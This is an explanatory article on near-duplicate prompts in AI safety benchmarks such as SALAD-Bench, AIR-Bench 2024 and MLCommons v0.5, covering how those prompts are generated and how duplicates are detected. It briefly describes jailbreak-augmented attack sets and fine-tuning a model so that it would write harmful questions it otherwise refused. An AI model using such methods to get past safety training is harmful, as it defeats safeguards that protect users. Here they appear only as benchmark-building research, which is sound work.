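# Near-duplicate prompts in AI safety benchmarks with many fine risk categories

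## Why fine risk categories need so many prompts

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that ask a language model for risky or harmful help, together with a rule for scoring the replies. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models and to find the kinds of harm that a model handles badly. Some of the larger benchmarks divide harm into dozens or hundreds of narrow categories and need thousands of prompts to fill them. Many of those prompts are near-duplicates, which make essentially the same request with different wording or minor details. The benchmark can then provide much less information than the same number of distinct prompts would.

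### How a safety benchmark works

An evaluator sends every prompt to the model under test, and a judge labels each reply. The judge is usually another language model with written instructions about what counts as harmful, because human judges are slow and expensive at this scale. The evaluator then averages the labels into a single figure, such as the refusal rate (the share of a benchmark's prompts that the model declines to help with) or the safety rate (the share of replies that the judge considers safe). The two rates usually rise and fall together, but a vague, harmless answer can count as safe without being a refusal.

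HarmBench is a widely used benchmark of modest size. Its catalogue page from Stanford AIMS, a Stanford University lab, lists 400 items on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, with results for 81 models. A classifier marks each reply safe or unsafe. The page lists the benchmark as saturated, which generally means that the best models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

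A single average doesn't show where a model fails. A model that gives safe replies to 95% of a benchmark's prompts might fail on one request in twenty across every subject, or it might fail on every request about one subject and none about the others. Somebody deciding whether to deploy the model would want to know which, so designers sort the prompts by type of harm and report a rate for each type.

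### Two hierarchies from 2024

Large benchmarks arrange types of harm in a risk hierarchy, with broad areas at the top and narrower ones beneath. Designers assign prompts directly to the lowest-level categories, called leaf categories. Scores for the broader areas come from pooling the leaves below them.

*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, February 2024) introduced a hierarchy of 6 domains, 16 tasks and 66 leaf categories. For example, the domain "Malicious Use" includes the task of fraud or deceptive action, which has leaves such as academic dishonesty, fake review generation and spam. The benchmark's base set has 21,318 plain questions. A language model wrote most of them, and the rest came from older datasets. Li and colleagues also built smaller sets from parts of the base set, including about 4,000 multiple-choice questions and 5,000 questions with added attacks, which are phrasings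 designed to get past a model's safety training.

They trained their own judge model, MD-Judge, to score the replies and reported safety rates. On the base set, Claude 2 reached 99.77%, GPT-4 93.49% and the small open model Vicuna-7B 44.46%. Unlike these totals, the breakdown by category showed that GPT-4 did best in the domain of information and safety harms and worst in representation and toxicity harms. Across the models, leaf categories on sexual content, such as pornography and erotic chat, tended to have lower safety rates than the rest.

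AIR-Bench 2024, which appeared in July 2024, divides risks much more finely. It has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, and 5,694 prompts to cover them. It draws its categories from government regulations and company policies. This probably explains much of the detail, because a regulation or usage policy lists many specific things a system must not do, and anyone checking a model against one rule needs a score for that rule.

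Dividing the number of prompts by the number of categories shows how quickly each level thins them out.

| Benchmark | Level | Categories | Average prompts per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | Domains | 6 | 3,553 |
| SALAD-Bench | Tasks | 16 | 1,332 |
| SALAD-Bench | Leaf categories | 66 | 323 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | First level | 4 | 1,424 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Second level | 16 | 356 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Third level | 45 | 127 |
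| AIR-Bench 2024 | Leaf categories | 314 | 18 |

SALAD-Bench's leaf categories vary widely in size. Theft has 964 questions, while trade affairs has 86. Li and colleagues say every category has at least 200 questions, but their own list of counts has several below that, including labor issues (114), government secrets (140) and PayPal lending (160). The list also contains 65 categories rather than 66, which would make the average 328. A typical SALAD-Bench leaf category still has roughly eighteen times as many prompts as a typical AIR-Bench one.

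### How evaluators use them now

Both benchmarks date from 2024, and evaluators still run them, although the models in their first published results are long out of date. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) published results for its model MAI-Thinking-1, using AIR-Bench as one of its public safety benchmarks. MAI-Thinking-1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 88. Microsoft AI ran the Claude test itself because it found that not all labs publish official results on benchmarks of this kind. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that almost all leading developers publish capability scores, but that their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains sparse".

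The two scores of 88 are averages over 314 leaf categories, so they can be equal even if the results in a given category differ widely.

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) describe current practice in more detail in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran both benchmarks in full on 26 small language models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They scored SALAD-Bench with the first version of MD-Judge. They ran AIR-Bench through HELM Safety, a Stanford suite for running several safety benchmarks in a standard way, with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge and separate scoring instructions for each category. Both judges date from 2024, the same year as the prompts.

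The HELM scheme gives a harmful reply 0, an ambiguous or partial one 0.5, and a safe one 1, so an AIR-Bench score of 88% does not necessarily mean that a model refused 88% of the requests. For example, a model that refuses half the prompts and gives ambiguous replies to the other half averages 75%.

The middle label was common for the small models. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with ambiguous replies counted as harmful, counted as safe, given partial credit or left out. The order of the models changed substantially on both AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench. MD-Judge does not give a middle label, so for SALAD-Bench they derived one from its estimated probability that a reply is unsafe. Larger models produced far fewer ambiguous replies on AIR-Bench, so the finding does not apply directly to systems like Microsoft's. Ambiguous replies are also a separate problem from repetition, since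 they would affect the rankings in the same way if every prompt were unique.

### Filling 314 leaves

A category needs a fair number of prompts for its score to be informative. With five prompts, the only possible refusal rates are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. One changed reply moves the rate by 5.6 percentage points with 18 prompts, and by about 0.3 with 323. A category also needs enough prompts to cover the range of requests within it. Even a narrow category such as fake review generation includes many different requests (praise for one's own restaurant, complaints about a competitor's, a batch of five-star ratings for an app), and a model may treat them differently.

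Suppose a designer wants only 20 prompts per category. A benchmark that used just the four top-level categories of AIR-Bench would need 80 prompts. It would need 320 for the 16 second-level categories, 900 for the 45 third-level categories, and 6,280 for the 314 leaf categories. Giving each leaf category as many prompts as the average SALAD-Bench category has would take more than 101,000.

One careful person can write eighty prompts in a few days. Writing 6,280 at ten minutes each would take about 1,050 hours, or half a year of full-time work, not counting the time to check them. Ten minutes is probably too low for the later prompts in each category, because the twentieth has to differ from the other nineteen and still fit a narrow category. The writer also has to know something about each of 314 subjects, some of which are obscure points of regulation.

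Smaller benchmarks avoid this because they aren't designed to give separate scores for so many categories. Simple Safety Tests, one of the other suites that Shaik and colleagues ran, has 100 short prompts about obviously unsafe requests. If HarmBench's 400 items were spread over AIR-Bench's lowest-level categories, each category would have little more than one item.

A designer who wants both fine categories and a reasonable number of prompts in each is under pressure to generate the prompts automatically, usually with a language model or a template, which is a fixed sentence or instruction with slots for different words. Either can fill a category in minutes, but neither guarantees that the prompts will differ in substance.

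The usual quality checks don't guarantee that prompts are distinct either. Li and colleagues had four of the paper's authors review a sample of 458 questions from SALAD-Bench. They judged 96.7% of the questions to be unsafe, and their choice of category matched the benchmark's label 94.3% of the time. These are good results, but the annotators judged each question separately, so a question could pass both checks and still be almost the same as another. Li and colleagues filtered for repetition in a separate step.

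### What counts as a near-duplicate

One of the risks in AIR-Bench 2024 is automated decision-making, where prompts ask a model to determine somebody's financial eligibility from a personal profile. In the benchmark's first round of tests most models simply gave a decision, with no warning against using it in practice. Three invented prompts in this spirit show where the line runs:

- "Maria is 34, earns $42,000 a year and has missed two card payments. Decide whether she qualifies for a personal loan."
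- "Should Maria get a personal loan? She makes $42,000 a year, is 34 years old and was late on two card payments. Give me a decision."
- "Write a rule that our software can use to score loan applicants by their postal code."

The two prompts about Maria are near-duplicates. They order and phrase the facts differently, but both ask the model to rule on the same person's application. The postal-code prompt is also about loan eligibility and could belong in the same leaf, but it asks for a general rule for sorting applicants. It also raises a different concern, since postal codes can stand in for race or income. A model might well agree to one of these requests and refuse the other.

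A model that refuses one prompt about Maria will usually refuse the other, so the second reply tells the evaluator little new. Adding rewordings raises the number of prompts in the category much faster than it raises the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

The word "essentially" matters in the definition because prompts can differ in their details and still make the same request. Raising Maria's salary to $45,000 doesn't change the request for the purposes of a safety test, which is meant to show whether the model will make such a decision at all. In other prompts, changing one word can change the risk category. SALAD-Bench has separate leaves for stereotypes about race and ethnicity, age, disability, gender, religion and location. If a question invites a sweeping claim about older workers, replacing "older" with the name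 of a religion moves it to another leaf, because it now tests for a different prejudice even though nearly every word is the same. Counting shared words would misjudge both this pair and the postal-code prompt, which has the same subject as its neighbors but makes a different request.

A designer may include reworded prompts deliberately, to test whether a model's caution depends on phrasing. It does if the model refuses the first prompt about Maria and answers the second. Rewordings measure how consistently a model responds to one request, but they reveal very little about how it responds to the other requests that a category score is supposed to cover.

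## How templates and language models produce repeated prompts

Designers add some reworded prompts to a benchmark on purpose and others by accident, depending on how they produce the prompts. SALAD-Bench relied mostly on a language model, and AIR-Bench 2024 combined language models with human editors. A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, used sentences that people wrote but is still highly repetitive.

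### SALAD-Bench: one instruction for every category

Commercial chat models usually refuse to write harmful questions. To get around this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on about 500 pairs of harmful questions and answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote such questions on request.

They then used the same template for every leaf category, changing only the number of questions and the name of the category. The template was a request for "diverse and detailed questions covering a broad range of topics" on the harmful side of the named subject, with a focus on methods and tools and nothing about causes. The replies became the benchmark's prompts.

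This step produced 15,433 of the 21,318 questions in the base set, or 72%. The other 5,885 came from eight public datasets, including 4,843 from HH-harmless and HH-red-team. Li and colleagues list GPT as the source of two of the public datasets, Do-Not-Answer and a multilingual set. These added 419 questions, so language models wrote at least 74% of the base set.

Besides filtering out repeats, Li and colleagues scored each question for harmfulness and dropped those below a threshold. This scoring step does not add variety, because near-duplicates get almost the same score and so both pass or both fail. An unusual question whose harm depends on context may be more likely to fall below the threshold than a blunt, familiar one.

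The smaller sets built on the base set repeat questions by design. For the attack set, Li and colleagues took about 4,000 questions that models did not commonly reject and combined them with 20 human-written jailbreak prompts (texts that try to talk a model out of refusing) and several automated attack methods. This produced about 240,000 candidates, or some 60 versions of each question. They kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe replies across their models. They did not limit how many versions of one question could be kept, so a few questions that models handle badly could account for many of the 5,000. The multiple-choice set uses each question twice, once to ask for the safe options and once to ask for the unsafe ones, so its roughly 4,000 items come from about 2,000 questions.

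### AIR-Bench 2024: base prompts and two rewordings

AIR-Bench 2024 needed far fewer prompts per leaf category, so people could work on each one. Language models and human editors produced 5 to 10 base prompts for every leaf category. GPT-4o then reworded each one in two ways, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority.

For the loan request about Maria, an invented set of three might look like this:

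- "Maria is 34, earns $42,000 a year and has missed two card payments. Decide whether she qualifies for a personal loan."
- "Maria's 34, maks $42,000 a year an has missed twa caird payments. Gonnae tell us if she gets the loan?"
- "Banking regulators agree that automated decisions are fairer than human ones. Maria is 34, earns $42,000 a year and has missed two card payments. Decide whether she qualifies for a personal loan."

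All three prompts ask for the same decision about the same person. The rewordings test whether a dialect or an expert's apparent approval changes the model's answer. The three prompts form a prompt family, which is the set of all prompts that designers make from one base prompt or template.

If every base prompt has both variants, the size of the benchmark should be a multiple of three, and 5,694 is 3 times 1,898. That would mean 1,898 base prompts, or about six per leaf, which fits the stated range of 5 to 10. This is an inference from the totals, and divisibility is weak evidence, since one in three whole numbers is a multiple of three. The dataset is public, so anyone can check whether the prompts in each leaf fall into sets of three.

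If the inference is right, the 18 prompts in an average leaf contain about six distinct requests. Some of those six may also overlap, because language models helped draft them. But an editor can spot duplicates much more easily among six base prompts than among the 300 or so questions in a typical SALAD-Bench leaf.

### MLCommons v0.5: repetition without a language model

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, described a benchmark of 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. They considered using AI to write the prompts but decided against it because they thought writing by hand would cover the categories more consistently.

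Experts in AI safety wrote 725 sentence fragments, and two other experts checked each one. Of these fragments, 550 describe an activity, such as "run an online scam", and 175 express a viewpoint. Vidgen and colleagues then inserted the fragments into 32 templates, which represent 13 types of interaction with a model. For example, a user can ask how to run an online scam, ask what will happen if they run one, say that they are going to, or mention that they once tried.

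Twenty-four of the templates fit activities, so each activity yields at least 24 prompts. Some of these differ in substance. "How do I run an online scam?" is a request for instructions, while "I once tried to run an online scam" contains no request, and the danger is that the model will encourage the user to try again. But 12 of the 24 templates fall into three groups of four, which cover how to carry out the activity, what its effects are, and whether to do it. The templates in each group are different phrasings of the same request.

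The number of prompts grows by multiplication, while the amount of writing grows only by addition. The effect is largest where a fragment has a slot of its own:

| Hazard category | Fragments | Prompts | Prompts per fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 100 | 2,050 | 20.5 |
| Hate | 100 | 27,250 | 272.5 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 110 | 2,290 | 20.8 |
| Non-violent crimes | 120 | 2,530 | 21.1 |
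| Sex-related crimes | 100 | 2,050 | 20.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 90 | 1,810 | 20.1 |
| Violent crimes | 105 | 5,110 | 48.7 |

Vidgen and colleagues attribute the large number of hate prompts to slots for protected groups, such as religions and ethnicities. The violent crimes category has similar slots for terrorist groups and terrorist actors.

In the benchmark's detailed counts for malicious users, one of the three types of user it imitates, the child exploitation and hate categories each have 50 activity fragments. The template about a past activity turns these into 50 prompts on child exploitation but 1,250 on hate, so each hate fragment must appear with an average of 25 groups. The counts show the same multiplication for 21 of the activity templates. That gives 50 × 21 × 25 = 26,250 prompts, nearly all of the 26,530 hate prompts for malicious users. Adding one more group to the list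 would add 1,050 prompts without anyone writing a new sentence.

As a result, hate prompts make up 63% of the benchmark. Vidgen and colleagues grade each category separately and take the worst grade as the overall result, so hate prompts don't dominate the final grade as they would in a simple average over all prompts.

The v0.5 paper acknowledges that the method "lacks diversity" and explains that the variations were included to test robustness. It also describes v0.5 as a preliminary version that nobody should use to judge the safety of a real system. The plan for later versions was to add AI-generated prompts, with human checks for quality and diversity. Evidence on how language models respond to open-ended requests suggests that those checks would probably find many repetitive prompts.

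### Why a model repeats itself when asked for "diverse" questions

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, given all the text so far (the context), and then drawing one at random. When somebody sends the same instruction in a new conversation, the context and the probabilities are the same, so the second reply differs from the first only because the words are drawn at random. Asking for "diverse" questions can affect variety within one list, because the earlier questions are part of the context for later ones, but it can't stop the model from repeating questions from a different conversation, because those aren't in the context.

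SALAD-Bench needed an average of about 235 model-written questions per category. If each reply contained 20 questions, that would take at least 12 replies. Suppose an obvious question has an 80% chance of appearing in any one reply. It would appear in nine or ten of the 12 replies, even if no reply repeated a question within itself.

The amount of repetition depends on how unevenly the model spreads probability across possible requests. Suppose each conversation yields one request, and request *i* comes up with probability *p*ᵢ. After *n* conversations, the expected number of different requests is the sum of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ over all possible requests. Suppose the model can write 1,000 different requests. If all are equally likely, 200 conversations should yield about 181 different ones. If ten of them share half the probability equally and the other 990 share the rest equally, 200 conversations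 should yield only about 105.

Language models probably have such favorites, partly because of the text they learn from. Some questions about spam are much more common in that text than others, so models produce those first. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, and if raters tend to prefer what is familiar, that training will favor typical answers even more. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments described below measure repetition without testing whether raters' tastes cause it.

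There is more direct evidence that models lose variety in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An et al., 2025) reviews earlier studies that found less varied output after training on human ratings, and similar effects after training on example answers alone. The second finding may arise because the standard training method rewards a model only for reproducing the answer in each example, not for giving other answers that would be just as good. The model used to build SALAD-Bench had gone through OpenAI's post-training and then further training on about 500 examples, which may have narrowed its output further.

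### Experiments on repetitive output

In their own experiment, Yun and colleagues gave five small models the same instructions with and without chat formatting. This formatting is the set of markers that chat software normally puts around each message to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The nine tasks included finishing a story, answering an everyday question and making up a news item. The researchers collected 1,024 outputs for each of the three most open-ended tasks, and ten replies to each of 512 prompts for the others.

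Yun and colleagues measured variety in most of the tasks with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1, and they subtracted it from 1 to get a distance. For the open-ended tasks, they measured how evenly the outputs were spread over different topics, places or titles.

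Output was more varied without the formatting in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, removing the formatting doubled the average distance between Llama 3 8B's replies to the same opening, from 0.19 to 0.38. A request for random news with the full formatting produced mostly science stories, while the bare instruction also produced sports, health and politics. Replacing the markers with plain labels for the user and the assistant recovered only part of the lost variety.

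Yun and colleagues suspect that the markers trigger behavior learned in post-training, because the model saw these markers in so many training examples. The instruction used to generate SALAD-Bench's prompts had the usual chat format, a system message followed by a user message, so the same effect probably occurred there, although Yun and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 100 open-ended queries that real users had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each query from every model. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas randomly paired answers from the whole pool had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

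The contrast is less striking than it looks, because any two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a metaphor about time. A fairer comparison would be with 50 people answering the same query. The examples are stronger evidence. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers formed two visible clusters, a larger one around the idea that time is a river and a smaller one around the idea that time is a weaver.

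A benchmark designer might try to get more variety by making the model's word choices more random. Jiang and colleagues did this with a high temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance, and min-p sampling, which screens out the least plausible words. Extreme repetition became less common, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Using several models might not help much either. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several identical phrases to describe a phone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Rewording a query also led to word-for-word overlaps. A designer who asks five models to fill one leaf could get much the same list five times. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, because companies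 keep their training details private, but they suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from each other's output.

In the largest of these experiments, *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) analyzed 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their procedure resembles the filling of a risk hierarchy. They crossed 15 poetic forms with 248 topics to get 3,720 combinations, then had 19 models write a request for each one. They sent all 70,680 requests to each of the 16 poem-writing models. With so many different requests, the quirks of a single instruction couldn't explain the results.

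The poems were still repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". But each model also produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes no more than two lines apart. The most common 1% of those pairs made up 30.7% to 49.8% of all occurrences, depending on the model.

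In a comparison set of 1,442 published human poems, the top 1% of pairs made up only 11.9%. That set is much smaller and has a different mix of forms and topics. A larger collection contains many more pairs that occur only once, which makes the top 1% a bigger group and probably increases its share, so some of the gap may come from collection size.

Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can produce variety but avoid it, which they call laziness. Uneven probabilities produce the same pattern without any motive. Rare rhymes are possible but seldom come up, like the 990 less likely requests in the earlier calculation.

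If a model can write 1,000 questions about spam but usually produces the same ten, a different context can bring out the others. Matthews and Hamilton report that output came close to human variety when prompts were especially rare or unusual, and they advise people who want varied text to ask for something specific. The SALAD-Bench instruction named a category and otherwise left the choice of question to the model.

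The figures come only from English poetry generated with each model's default sampling settings, so they can't be used to estimate repetition among harmful questions. A question that has to fit a narrow risk category leaves less room for variety than a poem does, so repetition within such a category could well be worse.

### Three kinds of repetition

An instruction like SALAD-Bench's typically produces accidental copies within a leaf. A model given the same instruction about spam a dozen times might write "Which programs send bulk email past spam filters?" in one reply and "What software helps mass emails get through a spam filter?" in another. The second question gives one request extra weight in the category's score simply because the model was likely to write it.

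Deliberate variants include AIR-Bench's rewordings, SALAD-Bench's attack versions and the four MLCommons templates that ask how to do something. To learn how phrasing affects a model's caution, an evaluator needs to compare variants of the same request. An evaluator who only averages over all the prompts counts three versions of Maria's loan application as three separate tests of the category.

Near-duplicate prompts appear across sibling leaves, which are categories under the same parent, when a designer reuses a sentence and changes one word. MLCommons repeats each sentence in its hate prompts for an average of 25 protected groups, and keeps all the copies in a single hate category. A benchmark with a separate leaf for each type of prejudice, as SALAD-Bench has for stereotypes, would spread them over several leaves. No leaf would look repetitive when read alone, even though the same sentence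 would appear in all of them.

A language model can produce near-duplicate prompts even when the designer doesn't intend it. SALAD-Bench used the same instruction for every leaf category, changing only the category name and the number of questions, so the model could easily write one question about age and then the same question about disability.

Copies of this kind are useful for comparing groups. If a model refuses to write an insult about one religion but agrees to write the same insult about another, the identical wording makes it clear that the choice of religion caused the difference. Deleting all but one copy would make that comparison impossible. Keeping them all counts one sentence many times in the overall score, and a model that has learned to refuse that sentence for one group will often refuse it for the rest.

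Deliberate variants and planned copies made by filling template slots are easy to trace if the designers keep records. MLCommons labels every prompt with the template and sentence fragment used to make it, so an evaluator can group related prompts exactly. Accidental copies have no labels linking them, so someone has to find them by comparing prompts.

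## How near-duplicate prompts are detected

Exact matching, the simplest method, finds only identical prompts. Comparing short character sequences also finds prompts with small edits, and comparing embeddings can find paraphrases. Comparing how models respond can link prompts that share neither wording nor subject. Every method except exact matching gives each pair of prompts a similarity score, so an evaluator also needs a threshold for linking pairs and a rule for turning linked pairs into groups.

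### Exact matching

A program first normalises every prompt, usually by converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation and extra spaces, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. It then turns each prompt into a hash, a short code that is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones. Prompts with the same hash are exact duplicates. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses the standard hash function SHA-256. The program reads each prompt only once, so the method is fast even for millions of prompts.

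The search has to cover the whole benchmark at once. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) compared collections of software-tool descriptions. An early version of its program removed repeats only within each file, so repeats across files remained and inflated one figure by fourteen points. In a benchmark with one file per leaf category, the same mistake would leave copies in sibling leaves undetected.

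### Shared character sequences

To find prompts with small differences, a program can cut each prompt into overlapping sequences of a few characters. With sequences of three, "bulk email" becomes "bul", "ulk", "lk ", "k e", " em", "ema", "mai" and "ail". The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of different sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

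"Bulk email" and "bulk emails" share 8 of 9 distinct three-character sequences, which gives a similarity of 0.89. "Bulk email" and "mass email" share only 4 of 12, which gives 0.33, although they mean the same thing.

The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of prompts. SALAD-Bench's 21,318 questions form about 227 million pairs, which a modern computer can handle. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) built a safety benchmark from a pool of about two million prompts, which form about two trillion pairs, and skipped fuzzy text matching because it would have taken too long.

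MinHash reduces the work by applying a hash function to every sequence in a prompt and keeping only the smallest value. Two prompts have the same smallest value when that value comes from a sequence they share, which happens with probability exactly J. With 128 different hash functions, the share of matching values estimates J with a standard error of about 0.035 when J is 0.8.

The program can then avoid comparing most pairs. Suppose it divides the 128 values into 16 bands of 8 and compares two prompts only if they match on every value in at least one band. Two prompts with similarity J are then compared with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶, which is 99.4% at a similarity of 0.85, 6% at 0.5 and 0.1% at 0.3. *CuratorKIT* uses three-character sequences with a default threshold of 0.85 and chooses the bands automatically.

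This method easily misses reworded prompts. The version of Maria's loan request that begins with a sentence about banking regulators contains the whole base prompt, but the extra sentence lowers the Jaccard similarity to roughly 0.6. The dialect version also changes the spelling.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many duplicates text matching misses. They searched a model's training data for items that pose the same task as problems in two programming benchmarks, then tried to find the confirmed pairs again with standard text-matching methods. No single method found more than 6.5% of them. MinHash with a threshold of 0.8, combined with a check for shared runs of 13 words, found 0.09% of the pairs for one benchmark and practically none for the other. Their definition of a duplicate is broad and includes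 training items that pose a more general version of the problem. Text matching should do better on questions that one language model wrote from one instruction, because their wording tends to be more alike.

### Embeddings and text redundancy

An embedding model can give "bulk email" and "mass email" similar lists of numbers even though most of their letters differ. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is the inner product (multiply the numbers position by position and add up the results) divided by the lengths of the two lists as vectors:

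cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, use this idea to define text redundancy. For two benchmark items *i* and *j*, it is the inner product of their embeddings:

R_text(i, j) = ⟨Emb(xᵢ), Emb(xⱼ)⟩

This equals the cosine similarity if the embeddings have length 1. An item's text redundancy is its average similarity to all the other items, and a benchmark's text redundancy is the average over its items.

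The similarity between two prompts is useful for finding near-duplicates, but the average across a benchmark isn't. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts made up of 500 identical pairs, and any two prompts from different pairs have a similarity of 0.3. Half of the prompts are redundant, but the average is 0.3007, because each prompt has only one copy among the 999 others. A benchmark on a single subject could have a much higher average without any near-duplicates.

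### Model responses and ranking redundancy

Once several models have taken a benchmark, an evaluator can compare prompts by their results. Wang and colleagues define the ranking redundancy of two items as the correlation between their scores across models:

R_ranking(i, j) = ρ(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here rᵢ holds one score per model for item *i*. In a safety benchmark, the score could be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. The averages for an item and for a whole benchmark work as before, except that they use the absolute value of each correlation.

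Correlation is stricter than simple agreement. Suppose ten models respond to two prompts and six refuse each prompt. If five models refuse both and three refuse neither, eight of the ten treat the prompts alike, and the correlation is 0.58. Now suppose nine models refuse each prompt, but a different model complies with each. Eight of the ten again treat the prompts alike, but only because nearly all the models refuse each prompt, and the correlation is −0.11.

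If every model refuses a prompt, its scores don't vary, so the correlation is undefined. Wang and colleagues removed items with little variation before their analysis. On a safety benchmark where most models score close to the maximum, this filter would exclude many prompts.

Two prompts can also be highly correlated without making the same request. In one set of school mathematics problems, the pair that Wang and colleagues give as the most redundant by ranking is a question about silver and gold pesos and a question about marks in a history test. These are not near-duplicates, but models that can solve one can usually solve the other, so either question may add little to a ranking of models.

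Similar text doesn't guarantee similar results. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, paired prompts with their nearest neighbors by embedding and checked how 66 models did on each pair. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, 64.2% of the models had the same outcome on both questions, compared with 64.0% for control pairs of the same category and difficulty. But the distance threshold was loose enough to link the closest 20% of all possible pairs, so most of these neighbors were probably related questions rather than rewordings.

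### Testing the methods on known paraphrases

A similarity measure can link two prompts that have the same topic but involve different harms. "How do I get mass emails past a spam filter?" and "How do I block mass emails with a spam filter?" use nearly the same words, but only the first is a request for help with spamming. A measure can also fail to link differently worded requests for the same harm, such as the plain and dialect versions of Maria's request.

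*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces RedundantQA, a test set that exposes both errors. It has 255 sets of questions on biology, economics, history and popular culture. Each set contains a reference question, two paraphrases with the same answer, and two distractors that share much of the wording but have a different answer. A language model wrote the sets from a few handmade examples, and then the model and human annotators checked them.

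One reference question is "Who was the first president of the United States?" Its distractor asks about the first vice president, and its paraphrase is "Who assumed leadership as America's first head of state?" If a program compares pairs of neighboring words, the reference shares 7 of 10 distinct pairs with the distractor, a Jaccard similarity of 0.7, and none with the paraphrase.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues reported how many paraphrases and how many distractors each measure identified as similar:

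| Measure | Paraphrases identified | Distractors wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of neighboring words | 4.5% | 53.7% |
| Embeddings from MiniLM | 54.1% | 21.1% |
| Embeddings from gte-Qwen2 | 26.9% | 33.5% |
| Correlation of many models' confidence in the right answer | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| Profiles fitted to many models' right and wrong answers | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Predictive similarity | 77.7% | 2.1% |

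MiniLM did better than the far larger gte-Qwen2, so size is not a reliable guide to choosing an embedding model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called predictive similarity, which compares the probabilities that one model assigns to possible next words when it answers each question.

Response-based measures have an advantage on this test because each paraphrase has the same answer as its reference question and each distractor has a different one. Harmful requests don't have a correct answer, and a cautious model may begin its replies to all of them with the same apology. Predictive similarity could then be high for unrelated requests just because the model refuses them all. Comparing only right and wrong answers worked poorly on this test, and a similar comparison may also work poorly on the many safety benchmarks that record only whether each reply was safe.

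Evaluators who act on false matches delete distinct prompts. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) compares embeddings and SimHash as ways to remove repeated prompts. SimHash gives similar texts similar short codes. The rate of wrongly removing distinct prompts was 14.8% with embeddings and 5.6% with SimHash. Embeddings also left more near-duplicates behind, 4.6% against 2.1%. Different thresholds might change this result.

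### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

The same cosine similarity can mean very different things in different embedding models. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six common models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another.

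The six models ranked the pairs about equally well, so their scores differed mostly in scale. Training tends to crowd embeddings into a narrow region, so even the embeddings of unrelated texts point in similar directions. How narrow the region is depends on the model's training. With two of the models, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of only about 0.2. Jiang and colleagues' figures for repetitive answers would probably differ with another embedding model.

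The appropriate similarity threshold also depends on the task. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.77 with Gemini embeddings to find overly similar factual questions. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026), the best threshold for matching scientific hypotheses with a Gemini embedding model was 0.89.

Default thresholds are therefore risky. The software agents that Zhu and colleagues used to build their benchmark typically set the threshold to 0.9, which left redundant prompts in the data. Zhu and colleagues lowered it to 0.75, which they found effective for the embedding model they used.

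### Setting a threshold

The most direct way is to label pairs by hand. People read a sample of pairs and decide whether each one makes the same request. The sample should include pairs from the whole range of similarities, because nearly all randomly chosen pairs are unrelated. For each possible threshold, the evaluator then calculates precision, the share of linked pairs that are true near-duplicates, and recall, the share of true near-duplicates that the threshold links. A common choice is the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the two:

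F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

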